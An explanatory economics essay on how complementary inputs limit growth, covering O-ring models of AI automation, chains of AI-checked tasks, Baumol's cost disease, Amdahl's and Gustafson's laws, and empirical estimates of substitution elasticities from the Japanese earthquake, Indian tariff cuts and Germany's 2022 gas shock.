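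Jones found the same thing when he used data on factories in the United States, China and India to compare a rich country with a poor one. In his main case, adding intermediate goods and weak links multiplied the income gap by 6.2. The figure was 6.8 when inputs were used in almost fixed proportions and 5.5 when the elasticity of substitution was one. Other assumptions about productivity gave multiples as low as 1.3. In the main case, the rich country was also 29 times as productive per worker as the poor one, while the United States was actually 8.9 times as productive as China and 14.6 times as productive as India. The calculation shows that the mechanism can have a large effect, but it is less reliable as a measure of how large.

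Jones still thought that weak links could explain why no single reform makes a poor country rich, since fixing one or two does little if several others remain weak. His own results imply that this argument is strongest where regulation, theft or bad roads keep resources from moving. The argument helps explain the appeal of special economic zones, where a foreign company can control many of the links at once.

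### What a worker does with the time saved

Workers in Kremer's model have a fixed level of skill. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead let the quality of work on each task depend on the time a worker gives it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can concentrate on the others. Gans gives the example, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

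Suppose a worker has six hours a day for three tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by six. A perfect day's output is worth $1,000. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.9.

| Tasks done by machine | Hours for each remaining task | Value of output | Left if machines cost $250 per task | Left if machines cost $100 per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $37 | $37 | $37 |
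| 1 | 3 | $225 | −$25 | $125 |
| 2 | 6 | $810 | $310 | $610 |
| 3 | none | $729 | −$21 | $429 |

At $250 per task, automating one task loses money, but automating two is the best choice. The first machine adds $188 a day to output, while the second adds $585 because it works alongside the first and leaves the worker free to do the last task properly. A firm that tested one machine at a time would reject both. This holds at any price between about $188 and $386. Below that range, each machine is worth buying on its own.

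The worker can also gain from automation. Suppose machines cost $100 and cannot do the last task. The worker and two machines then produce $610 after the cost of the machines, compared with $37 by hand, so there is far more money from which to pay the worker. But once a machine can do the last task, the firm can earn $429 with no worker at all. It will then pay the worker at most $181, the difference between $610 and $429. Pay can therefore rise as the first tasks go and fall when the last one becomes replaceable, even if the firm never actually replaces the worker. (Growth models of AI apply similar reasoning to the last tasks left to people across a whole economy.)

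Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how much work people will lose. On such an index, the job in the example would count as two-thirds automated when the worker is most valuable. But higher pay doesn't guarantee that every worker keeps a job. Gans points out that if clients want no more legal work than before, law firms may need fewer lawyers.

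Firms can also change the job. Gans, in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that a firm may combine the tasks left after automation into one broad role or divide them among specialists, and that this choice changes which skills earn a high wage. Once AI can read scans, for example, a hospital might ask its radiologists to both consult with other doctors and oversee the software, or hire someone else to oversee the software.

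Automation may also come in bundles if workers learn from one task how to do another. *Workflows and Automation* models a cluster of related tasks in which automating the first few has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Output rises more when machines can do the remaining tasks.

### Chains of AI steps

The order of the tasks makes no difference in the radiologist's case, but it is central to Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to an AI system and check the result. If a check takes time t and the AI succeeds with probability q, the person needs 1/q attempts on average, so the step costs t/q of the person's time. The AI can also do several steps in a row, with a check only at the end. The chain then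 costs

t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time needed to check the last step. The qualities multiply as in Kremer's model, but a failure costs another attempt instead of the whole product.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| | Time by hand | Time per check | AI success rate | Expected time with AI alone on this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
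| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4. Giving all three to the AI as a chain lowers the total to 15.6, even though the AI fails at the second step 70 percent of the time. The saving comes from the first step, which the AI almost always gets right but which is slow to do by hand and equally slow to check. Including the second step in the chain lets the person skip checking the first.

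The time AI saves also depends on whether the steps that suit it are next to each other. In another of their examples, two easy steps each take 8 units of time by hand or 6 to check, and the AI succeeds at each 70 percent of the time. Two harder steps each take 6 by hand, and the AI rarely succeeds at them. If easy and hard steps alternate, the person does everything by hand, which takes 28 units. If the easy steps are adjacent, the AI can do both before a single check, and the total falls to 24.2. An earlier version of the paper compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples as one block of preparation, whereas a tutor alternates between such tasks and talking to the student.

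Gradual progress in AI can therefore have sudden effects. In the example with adjacent easy steps, the firm hands neither step to the AI until the AI's success rate on each reaches about 61 percent, and then it hands over both at once.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on data about which work tasks people already use AI for. Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other in a job's sequence. People were more likely to use AI for similar tasks in jobs where AI also did the neighbouring tasks, and they used it for fewer of the AI-suited tasks in jobs where those tasks were scattered. A language model ordered the tasks in one dataset, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order. This is useful evidence that neighbouring tasks matter, but it does not isolate the effect of needing fewer checks. For instance, a company that has put its data in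 a form AI can read might use AI for several adjacent steps even if someone checked each one.

The model also assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. This is doubtful when the AI both collects the data and writes the report, because an error in the data may not be visible in the text. Demirer and colleagues reply that chains would still save time if each added step lengthened the check by less than the time needed to handle that step separately.

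### Checking, repeating and backing up

The multiplication in Kremer's formula lowers output most when nobody notices a mistake until the product is finished. A product might need ten one-hour steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success. If workers discover mistakes only at the end and have to start again, one good product takes 28.7 hours of work on average. If they notice a mistake at once but it still ruins the product, the average is 18.7 hours. If they can simply repeat the failed step, it is 11.1 hours, close to the ten hours needed without mistakes.

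Kremer considered production done in sequence, where a mistake at a later step destroys more earlier work. In that case, the best workers should do the last steps. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable.

Backups weaken the multiplication too. If two people independently attempt each of the ten tasks and one success is enough, the quality of each task rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and output rises from 35 to 90 percent of the maximum. Twice the labour gives about 2.6 times the output, so quantity can replace quality in such work. Backups can also reverse the rule that workers of equal skill should work together. If the four workers, two with a skill of 0.9 and two with a skill of 0.5, were pilots and their backups, two mixed crews would complete 1.90 flights on average, while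 two crews of equal skill would complete 1.74. Backups help less when failures have a common cause. For example, cold weather that stiffens one seal may also stiffen the spare.

Researchers have mostly not measured how strongly qualities multiply in real jobs. Kremer also described a version with decreasing returns to skill, in which similar workers still work together but small differences in skill lead to even smaller differences in pay. He thought the right version probably varied by industry. For automation, Gans wants researchers to record how workers divide their time before and after a firm adopts AI, and how well they do the tasks that remain. Without such records, researchers can't tell whether a rise in output after automation comes from better work on the remaining tasks or only from the machine's speed.

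## Baumol's cost disease and Amdahl's law

When a machine takes over part of a job, the worker can spend the saved time on the rest, as Gans's radiologist does. Two papers consider what happens when one part of the work keeps getting faster and the other never does. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, wrote about an economy divided between manufacturing and services. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, wrote about calculations divided among many processors. In both cases, the part that doesn't speed up takes a growing share of the time, and overall progress slows.

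### Shirts and haircuts

Baumol distinguished work in which labour is only a means to a product from work in which labour is the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing them. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and critics and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce it. Teaching is similar, because people often judge a school by the size of its classes. He considered the difference a matter of degree, since even a lecturer saves time by flying to a lecture.

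Suppose 100 workers make shirts and cut hair, and people always want equal numbers of shirts and haircuts. At first, a shirt takes a worker as long as a haircut. Shirt-making productivity then doubles every period, while the time per haircut stays the same.

| Shirts per worker | Workers making shirts | Workers cutting hair | Output of each | Growth | Cost of a haircut, in shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
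| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | | 1 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33% | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% | 4 |
| 8 | 11.1 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 11% | 8 |

Each doubling of shirt-making productivity lets some shirt makers become hairdressers, but fewer than the last one did because fewer shirt makers are left. Output can never exceed 100 of each, because 100 haircuts would take the whole workforce.

If productivity in the progressive sector grows continuously at a rate r, total output grows at

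r/(1 + Ke^(rt))

where t is time and K is the initial number of workers in the stagnant sector for each worker in the progressive one. This is r multiplied by the share of workers still in the progressive sector. With r at 3 percent and the workforce evenly divided at the start, growth falls from 1.5 percent a year to 0.55 percent after 50 years and 0.14 percent after a century.

The last column of the table shows what economists call the cost disease. Hairdressers' wages have to keep up with shirt makers' wages, or people would stop becoming hairdressers. If wages and productivity in shirt-making both rise by 2 percent a year, a shirt costs the same to make, but a haircut costs 2 percent more each year. Baumol used this to explain why American cities were short of money. Most of their spending went on schools, police, hospitals and similar services, so their costs rose even under mayors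 who had promised to eliminate waste.

The people in the example are better off on average despite the disease. They have 89 haircuts and 89 shirts instead of 50 of each, even though a haircut now costs eight times as many shirts. But the disease can hurt anyone whose income has not kept up with wages in general. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) therefore examines what could be done when rising inequality leaves poorer people unable to afford some services.

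### Whether buyers stay with the stagnant good

Growth slows in the example because people insist on one haircut per shirt. If they replaced some haircuts with shirts as haircuts became more expensive, fewer workers would have to move from shirt-making to haircutting. The next table shows the outcome for different elasticities of substitution (σ) between the two goods in consumption, once shirt-making is eight times as productive.

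| σ | Workers cutting hair | Haircuts | Shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 74 | 209 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 711 |

When σ = 1, people always spend half their income on each good, so nobody changes jobs and growth does not slow. When σ is above one, workers leave hairdressing and growth speeds up. When σ is below one, people buy more shirts for each haircut, but spending and workers move to haircuts and growth still falls towards zero, though later.

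Baumol expected the stagnant sector to keep its share of output only if higher prices put off few buyers, if people wanted more of the service as they grew richer, or if a government subsidised it. Higher education met the first two conditions, since parents went on paying higher fees for degrees that good jobs required. Fine pottery and grand houses did not meet them, and he observed that such houses had almost disappeared because they took so much labour to run. He feared that amateurs would take over some activities that professionals could no longer afford to provide.

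A stagnant service may also gain a close substitute that is not stagnant. Baumol acknowledged that recordings and broadcasts became such substitutes for live music. Whether music counts as stagnant then depends on whether the listener wants a concert or only the sound.

### Tests on American industries

The economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on American industry data for 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). The data strongly supported the prediction about costs. For each percentage point by which an industry's annual productivity growth lagged, its relative price rose about one point a year faster. Output grew more slowly in stagnant industries than in others, so buyers were shifting away from their goods, unlike in the first table, where the mix stays constant. But the shift was too slow to prevent a slowdown. Nordhaus estimated that the growing weight of stagnant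 industries had lowered annual productivity growth by roughly half a percentage point over the half-century.

The results for employment were less clear. Outside manufacturing, hours and jobs tended to grow more slowly in industries with rapid productivity growth, as Baumol's model implies. The pattern did not hold within manufacturing, perhaps because a manufacturer that cuts its prices can take customers from other producers, including foreign ones.

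Productivity in services is also hard to measure, which weakens any such test. If statisticians measure a school's output by the hours its teachers work, its measured productivity cannot rise, however much the pupils learn. The finding on prices has a similar weakness, because statisticians who overlook an improvement in a service will overstate its price increase and understate its productivity growth by the same amount.

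### When firms buy the service

In *Must the growth rate decline?*, Oulton (1999) accepted Baumol's reasoning for haircuts but not for services that firms buy from other firms. He compared an economy that produces cars and haircuts with one that produces cars and business services, such as accounting, which only car makers buy.

Let productivity grow by 2 percent a year in car-making and by 0.5 percent in the service. Total productivity then grows as follows.

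| Share of workers in the service | Consumers buy the service (haircuts) | Car makers buy the service |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

A car worker who becomes a hairdresser moves from work that improves by 2 percent a year to work that improves by 0.5 percent. One who becomes an accountant for the car industry still helps to make cars. The 2 percent improvement in car-making applies to the accountant's work too, because it raises the number of cars that a given amount of labour and accounting can produce, and the improvement in accounting adds to it.

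Growth speeds up in this way only if productivity in business services is rising at least a little and car makers can easily replace their own labour with bought-in services, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above one. As accounting becomes more productive, it gets cheaper relative to labour. If σ is above one, car makers buy so much more of it that accounting firms need a larger share of the workforce. If σ is below one, that share shrinks, and growth in the example drifts down towards 2 percent. Even then, growth never falls below the rate in car-making, so it does not slide towards the slowest sector's rate as Baumol predicted.

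Oulton applied the argument to Britain between 1973 and 1995. He measured growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in the quantity of inputs does not explain. TFP grew by 0.68 percent a year in financial and business services and by 0.90 percent in manufacturing. The financial and business sector's gross output rose from 8 to 20 percent of the economy's final output between 1979 and 1995, mostly through sales to other industries. He calculated that this shift raised Britain's overall TFP growth by 0.08 percentage points a year, to 0.94 percent.

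The gain is small, but Baumol's model predicts a loss. The American evidence is weaker. Business services and finance grew there too, but one dataset Oulton cites shows total factor productivity falling in American finance, insurance and property between 1977 and 1991. If that is right, a shift into those industries reduced growth. Oulton suspected that statisticians had underestimated the industries' output.

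His British figures also show that services as a group are a poor match for the idea of a stagnant sector. Transport and communications had the fastest TFP growth of all ten sectors, at 1.80 percent a year. In the distributive trades, mainly shops and wholesalers, TFP grew only 0.24 percent a year, which fits Baumol's view that self-service and supermarkets had raised retail productivity without making it grow continuously.

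Oulton's argument does not apply to services that consumers buy directly, such as nursing care. Hartwig (2013) reports that a later model by Sasaki vindicated Baumol's result. In that model, firms and consumers both buy services, and growth declines in the long run whatever the elasticity of substitution between labour and bought-in services. The business services Oulton describes, such as accounting, may delay the slowdown for decades, but as long as consumers keep a roughly fixed mix of goods and services, the services they buy directly eventually employ most of the workforce.

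### Amdahl's law

Amdahl was arguing against the view that single processors had reached their limits and that progress required linking many together. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed were for housekeeping, or managing data rather than doing the main calculation, and that share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought that a specialised machine might cut housekeeping to half its level, but very probably not to a third. The remaining housekeeping would then limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

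His paper contains no equations, but the rule that now has his name is easy to derive. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. A share p of it can run s times as fast, and the rest, called the serial fraction when the speed-up comes from extra processors, runs as before. The job now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the speed-up is

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If 19 hours of a 20-hour job can be sped up, p is 95 percent.

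| s | Hours for the 19-hour part | Total hours | Speed-up | Share of time on the untouched part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 1.19 | 16.8 | 84% |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 20 | 100% |

Before the other part is sped up, halving the untouched hour would shorten the job by only 2.5 percent. Once the other part runs 100 times faster (s = 100), halving that hour raises the overall speed-up from 16.8 to 29, while making the other part infinitely fast would raise it only to 20. Amdahl concluded that work on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by very nearly as much.

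Irregular boundaries and uneven material in a physical simulation can also force some steps to run in sequence, even when the calculation looks easy to divide among processors. Amdahl thought the most likely case was 25 percent housekeeping, with another 10 percent of the operations forced into sequence. By the formula, 32 processors would then finish the job only 2.7 times as fast as one.

Amdahl was more hopeful about speeding up the serial part. At the time, a computer's performance rose roughly with the square of its cost, so doubling the hardware in a single processor could be expected to give four times the performance. Two processors sharing a memory would take 2.2 times the hardware and deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes have to wait for each other. He admitted that nobody could say how engineers would overcome the next bottleneck in a single processor,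 but said they had always managed it before. His law assumes that the speed of the serial part stays fixed, though he expected it to improve.

### Why the two results match

The shirts and haircuts example follows Amdahl's law with p = 1/2, because half the labour in each pair of goods goes into the shirt. With s = 8, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.78, which matches the rise in output from 50 to 88.9.

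Both cases involve fixed proportions. Every customer wants one shirt per haircut, and every run of the program needs all its serial and parallel steps. Both cases differ from the table-making workshop in what happens to the time saved. The workshop's spare carpenters stood idle because they could not run the planing machine. Shirt makers can switch to cutting hair, so output can approach 100 of each. If they could not switch, output would stay at 50 of each however fast they worked.

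This movement of labour makes fixed proportions look more flexible than they are. In the CES function, set ρ to −1, which means that σ is 0.5. Then put s in place of L, 1 in place of K, and p in place of α:

Y = (p/s + (1 − p))^(−1)

This is Amdahl's formula. An economist who observed how output responds to faster shirt-making could therefore estimate an elasticity of 0.5 between the productivities of the two kinds of work, even though people don't substitute shirts for haircuts. The estimate would predict output correctly as long as workers could change jobs, but it would be far too optimistic if the remaining work required a licence or ten years of training.

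A parallel computer does not move all of its resources in this way. With 100 processors working on the 20-hour job, 99 stand idle during the serial hour, so the machine uses only 17 percent of its capacity. The job finishes sooner because the processors share the 19-hour part, but the idle ones can't help with the serial hour. They can work on somebody else's job, however. A computer centre that gives each of 100 users one processor completes 100 jobs in 20 hours, with almost no idle time. Amdahl's law limits how soon one job can finish, not how many jobs a centre can complete in a week. (The same distinction matters for large numbers of AI workers running in parallel.)

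### Gustafson's larger problems

In the 1980s, a group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs with serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 percent on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of about 110 to 200 for those fractions. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speed-ups of 1,021 for a calculation of stress in a beam, 1,020 for a simulation of surface waves and 1,016 for a simulation of unstable fluid flow.

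The group had made the problems larger. Gustafson argued that people with a more powerful computer seldom run the old problem in less time. They use a finer grid or add detail until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. Loading the program and other serial work take roughly the same time as before, so nearly all the new capacity goes into the parallel part. If s′ is the serial share of the time on a machine with N processors, the speed-up is

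N + (1 − N)s′

Scaled speed-up compares the parallel run with the time one processor would need for the same enlarged problem. Suppose a user with 100 processors still lets the job run for 20 hours. One hour is serial, and in the other 19 the machine does 1,900 processor-hours of work. A single processor would take 1,901 hours, so the speed-up is 95, instead of the 16.8 that Amdahl's law gives for the original 20-hour job.

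Amdahl's formula gives the same answer once p describes the enlarged job, whose serial hour is only 0.05 percent of the work. Gustafson's result is therefore consistent with the formula. He showed that a program's p can change with the size of the job, so a forecast that holds p constant can be badly wrong. In a caption for a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel likewise wrote that enlarging the problem makes the serial part negligible.

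The reply resembles the σ = 1 row of the table on shirts and haircuts. The user spends 5 percent of the time on serial work before and after the speed-up, just as half the workers in that row keep cutting hair, and uses all the gain to do more of the part that has become faster. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra output. A speed-up of 95 means the machine does 95 times as much calculation, but an engineer may learn little from refining a beam model that is already accurate enough.

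Gustafson's argument applies to an oil company that wants a more detailed picture of the rock under a field and is willing to wait overnight for it. It doesn't help a forecaster who needs tomorrow's weather sooner, because doing a larger calculation in the same time does not produce the forecast any earlier. It also doesn't help if the serial part grows along with the problem. If a simulation ten times as large also takes ten times as long to load, p stays at 95 percent and the limit is still 20.

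Many simulations fall in between. When researchers halve the spacing of a three-dimensional grid, they get eight times as many points, which eight times as many processors can handle. But a finer grid often also requires shorter time steps, and each step has to wait for the result of the previous one. Halving the time step roughly doubles the run time, even if the work within each step divides perfectly among the processors.

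## How readily one input replaces another

A missing part can stop a car factory for weeks. Over decades, though, car makers have replaced much of their steel with aluminium and plastic, and many of their welders with robots. For the same input, it can therefore be right to assume fixed proportions over weeks and easy substitution over decades. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, range from almost zero to more than three, largely because researchers have measured different inputs over different lengths of time.

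### Why time and scale matter

In the short run, a firm has to work with the machines, contracts and product designs it already has. Suppose each existing machine needs a fixed number of workers, but the firm replaces a tenth of its machines every year and can choose any design for the new ones. Wages then rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machinery, and the firm orders machines that use 10 percent more capital per worker. After one year, its overall ratio of capital to labour is only about 1 percent higher, so an economist would estimate σ at 0.1. The estimate would be 0.5 after five years and 1 after ten.

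An industry can shift away from an expensive input even if none of its firms changes its methods, because customers can switch to firms that use less of it. Over decades, inventors can also develop methods that did not exist when the input became scarce.

### Months: the 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 cut its manufacturing output by roughly 15 percentage points within a month. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used the disaster to study what American plants do when parts stop arriving. They focused on Japanese-owned firms in the United States, where inputs from Japan made up nearly 22 percent of costs, compared with 1 percent at other firms. They compared these firms with other multinationals, weighted to match them in size and industry. Monthly output figures were not available, so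 they used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico instead.

Suppose a plant loses 30 percent of an input that accounts for 22 percent of its costs, and everything else stays the same. Its output would fall by about 7.5 percent if σ were 1, and by 30 percent under fixed proportions. The Japanese-owned firms were close to fixed proportions, since their output fell immediately and about one-for-one with their imports.

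Output could fall one-for-one with imports even if σ were above zero, because a plant that could freely dismiss workers and cancel other orders might shrink all its inputs together. But Boehm and colleagues found that firms did not significantly adjust their workforces, which makes this explanation unlikely. With a fuller model, they estimated σ at 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and at 0.03 between materials as a whole and the combination of capital and labour. For other firms that used Japanese inputs, σ between materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62.

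Over a period of months, then, the workshop's minimum formula describes these firms well. But they may be an extreme case. Foreign-owned firms in the United States get 71 percent of their imported inputs from within their own corporate group, and those parts may be hard to buy elsewhere. Managers also had little reason to redesign a product if they expected the usual supplier to reopen by summer.

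Inside Japan, the damage spread well beyond the coast. Vasco Carvalho, in Jesus College's *Research shows how supply chain disruptions increased the economic impact*, points out that the stricken area accounted for too little of Japan's GDP to explain the national slowdown by itself. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, found that the disruption reached the direct and indirect suppliers and customers of the firms it hit. They estimate that the disaster, including these effects, lowered Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. An earlier version of the study found losses among customers two and three steps down the supply chain. It also found that firms with trading partners in the stricken area tended to form new trading relationships, the kind of response to a shortage that Hirschman expected.

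### Lockdowns and inputs that can wait

An input-output table like Leontief's includes everything an industry buys, whether or not production would stop without it. A steelworks buys iron ore and management advice, and a strict reading of the table implies that the steelworks must close if either supplier does.

Anton Pichler and colleagues relaxed this assumption when they forecast the effects of Britain's first pandemic lockdown. For their model, described in *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (2022), industry analysts rated each industry's inputs as critical, important or non-critical in the short run. A steelworks in the model stops when its ore runs out but can keep running for months without consultants. In May 2020 the team forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019. The official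 estimate was later 22.1 percent. A version of the model that treated every input as essential greatly overestimated the fall.

The forecast was very close, but a single national total is a limited test of how shortages spread, because many restaurants and shops closed on government orders or for lack of customers. The fixed proportions in planning tables may hold for a short list of critical inputs, but a planner who cannot tell which inputs are critical will see bottlenecks almost everywhere.

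### Years: Indian factories after tariff cuts

India began to cut its import tariffs sharply in 1991. Rates that had varied widely converged on about 30 percent, so some materials became much cheaper relative to others. Peter and Ruane (2022), in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, compared what factories spent on different inputs in 1989 and 1996. They used only the price changes attributable to the tariff cuts, because a factory's new technology can alter both what it buys and what those inputs cost.

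Between eight broad groups of materials, such as metals, wood and paper, and rubber and plastics, they estimated σ at 3.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.8 to 4.4. If metal becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to plastic, a factory with this σ reduces its ratio of metal to plastic by about 26 percent. The earthquake estimates are far lower:

| | Japanese-owned firms, over months | Indian factories, over up to seven years |
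|---|---|---|
| Between materials | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Between materials or other bought-in inputs and capital with labour | 0.03 | 0.6 |

The countries and categories differ, so time may not explain the whole gap. But *Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2026) also found much lower elasticities in India over shorter periods and for temporary price changes. Some of the long-run substitution may have come from factories changing what they made. For example, a factory that switches from metal buckets to plastic ones appears in the data to have replaced metal with plastic, even though supplying a customer who needs a metal bucket still takes metal.

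Peter and Ruane (2018) linked the question to the dispute over balanced growth. If materials replace one another poorly, one unproductive industry limits output in the others, which strengthens the case for a big push. Their estimate of 3.1 for the elasticity of substitution between materials weakens that case. In their model, raising a single Indian industry's productivity to the American level brings gains that average 42 percent more than under fixed proportions. The estimate also counts against the assumption in Jones's 2011 model that intermediate goods are complements.

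The result does not extend to every input. Peter and Ruane estimated that σ between energy, materials and services as groups was only 0.4, even after up to seven years, so cheap steel does little for a factory with unreliable electricity. *Input substitution in electricity generation and industrial production* (Aggarwal, 2026) found that labour and electricity were strong complements in Indian manufacturing, while σ between coal and renewable generation was 2.0 to 3.3. A country may therefore overcome a shortage of coal-fired power by switching to renewables, but a general shortage of electricity would keep limiting its manufacturers. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin, 2026) found that substitution also differs meaningfully between American sectors, whereas earlier estimates had assumed it did not.

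### Capital and labour

Economists have spent far more effort on σ between capital and labour. It is hard to measure because a better machine may come on the market while wages are rising, and firms might have bought much of the extra machinery even if wages had not risen.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies for *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2021). The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable. But publication bias, which arises when researchers prefer to report positive, statistically significant estimates, can inflate such an average. Suppose the true σ is 0.4. A study with a standard error of 0.1 will usually produce an estimate near 0.4, which is significant and gets reported. A study with a standard error of 0.5 needs an estimate of about 1 to reach significance, so it tends to be published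 only if it overestimates σ. Less precise estimates did tend to be larger in the published studies, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5.

The average fell further, to 0.3, when Gechert and colleagues gave more weight to the methods they considered best. The most important choices were to compare industries instead of countries and to use information about the return on capital as well as wages. They acknowledge that these preferences are subjective, but the top of their 95 percent confidence interval is 0.6, which is still hard to reconcile with Cobb-Douglas.

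Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, started from individual American factories. Wages differ between places, partly for reasons unrelated to manufacturing technology, such as a climate that people like to live in. By comparing factories in different places, they estimated σ within a factory at about 0.3 to 0.5. They then calculated σ for manufacturing as a whole, which in the simplest version of their model is

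(1 − χ)σ + χε

where ε is the elasticity of demand for each factory's product, and χ measures how much factories differ in their use of capital. It is zero if all factories use the same mix, and one if each uses only capital or only labour.

In a simple example, two factories are the same size, but capital makes up 20 percent of costs at one and 50 percent at the other. A 10 percent wage rise increases costs by about 8 percent at the first and 5 percent at the second, so some customers move to the second. Here χ is about 0.1. If σ within each factory is 0.4 and ε is 3, the elasticity for the two together is 0.66. It would be 0.3 even if both factories used capital and labor in fixed proportions. For American manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval's full calculation gives 0.5 to 0.7, with about a third of the substitution coming from shifts between factories. Allowing for changes in the available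 technology would move the figure closer to 1.

Jones and Tonetti report a third estimate, 0.4 to 0.5, which they say Young (2025) obtained by fitting a production function with capital, labour and intermediate inputs. They treat all such figures as upper limits for σ between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can give a machine a task that people used to do, so capital and labour may replace each other fairly easily even if no task can replace another. For this reason, their model of automation uses 0.3. Their slides from two months earlier, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), used 0.5.

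Together these estimates favour Baumol's slowdown and the weak-link models over models in which abundant machinery can fully make up for scarce workers. But they come from periods when machines could do only some of the work, and σ between capital and labour could change if machines could do the rest.

### Why an input's cost share can mislead

An input that makes up 1 percent of costs seems unimportant. By a standard rule, known as Hulten's theorem, a small change in its supply changes output by about 1 percent as much, so losing 30 percent of it should cost about 0.3 percent of output. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) that this rule can fail badly for large changes. With a CES function in which the other inputs stay fixed, the effects on output are:

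| σ | Supply falls by 30% | Supply rises by 30% | Supply grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36% | +0.26% | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | −0.43% | +0.23% | +1.0% |
| 0.1 | −2.3% | +0.10% | +0.11% |
| 0 | −30% | none | none |

The cost share is a good guide only while it stays near 1 percent. At σ = 0.1, an input that loses 30 percent of its supply becomes so expensive that it accounts for 20 percent of costs, and each further loss does about twenty times as much damage as the first. When supply grows, the input's price and cost share fall, so each addition is worth less. Complementarity therefore makes large losses worse and large gains smaller than the initial cost share would imply. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that accounting for this almost tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s energy crisis on world output.

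In their slides, Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If the tasks it performs became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. If tasks that make up a third of the economy became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 14 percent at σ = 0.25, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. Tasks are complements at all three values, so evidence that σ is below one is not enough to forecast the gain.

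The table also assumes that workers and machines stay where they are. The loss is smaller if they can move into producing the scarce input, as in Jones's account of weak links.

### Germany without Russian gas

Events in Germany tested these numbers in 2022. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas, and after the invasion of Ukraine, economists disagreed about what a sudden stop in supplies would do to the German economy. Gas made up only about 1 percent of that economy, but the chemical, glass and steel industries depended on it.

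Rüdiger Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* (2022) that Germany would lose 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP if it had to manage with about 30 percent less gas. They considered very low elasticities because, as Peter and Ruane note, short-run estimates are the relevant ones for such a question. (The σ = 0.1 row in the table gives 2.3 percent.) The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their whole economy. The economist Tom Krebs put the production losses at roughly 3 to 8 percent of GDP, before counting weaker consumer demand.

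Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany from June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann examined the result in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Gas consumption fell by about 20 percent, and by 26 percent in industry. Energy-intensive production dropped sharply, but total industrial output changed little and the economy had only a mild recession. Some chemical firms, for example, imported ammonia instead of making it from gas, which replaced gas used in Germany with gas used abroad. A plant engineer who was asked whether the process could run without gas might never have mentioned this option.

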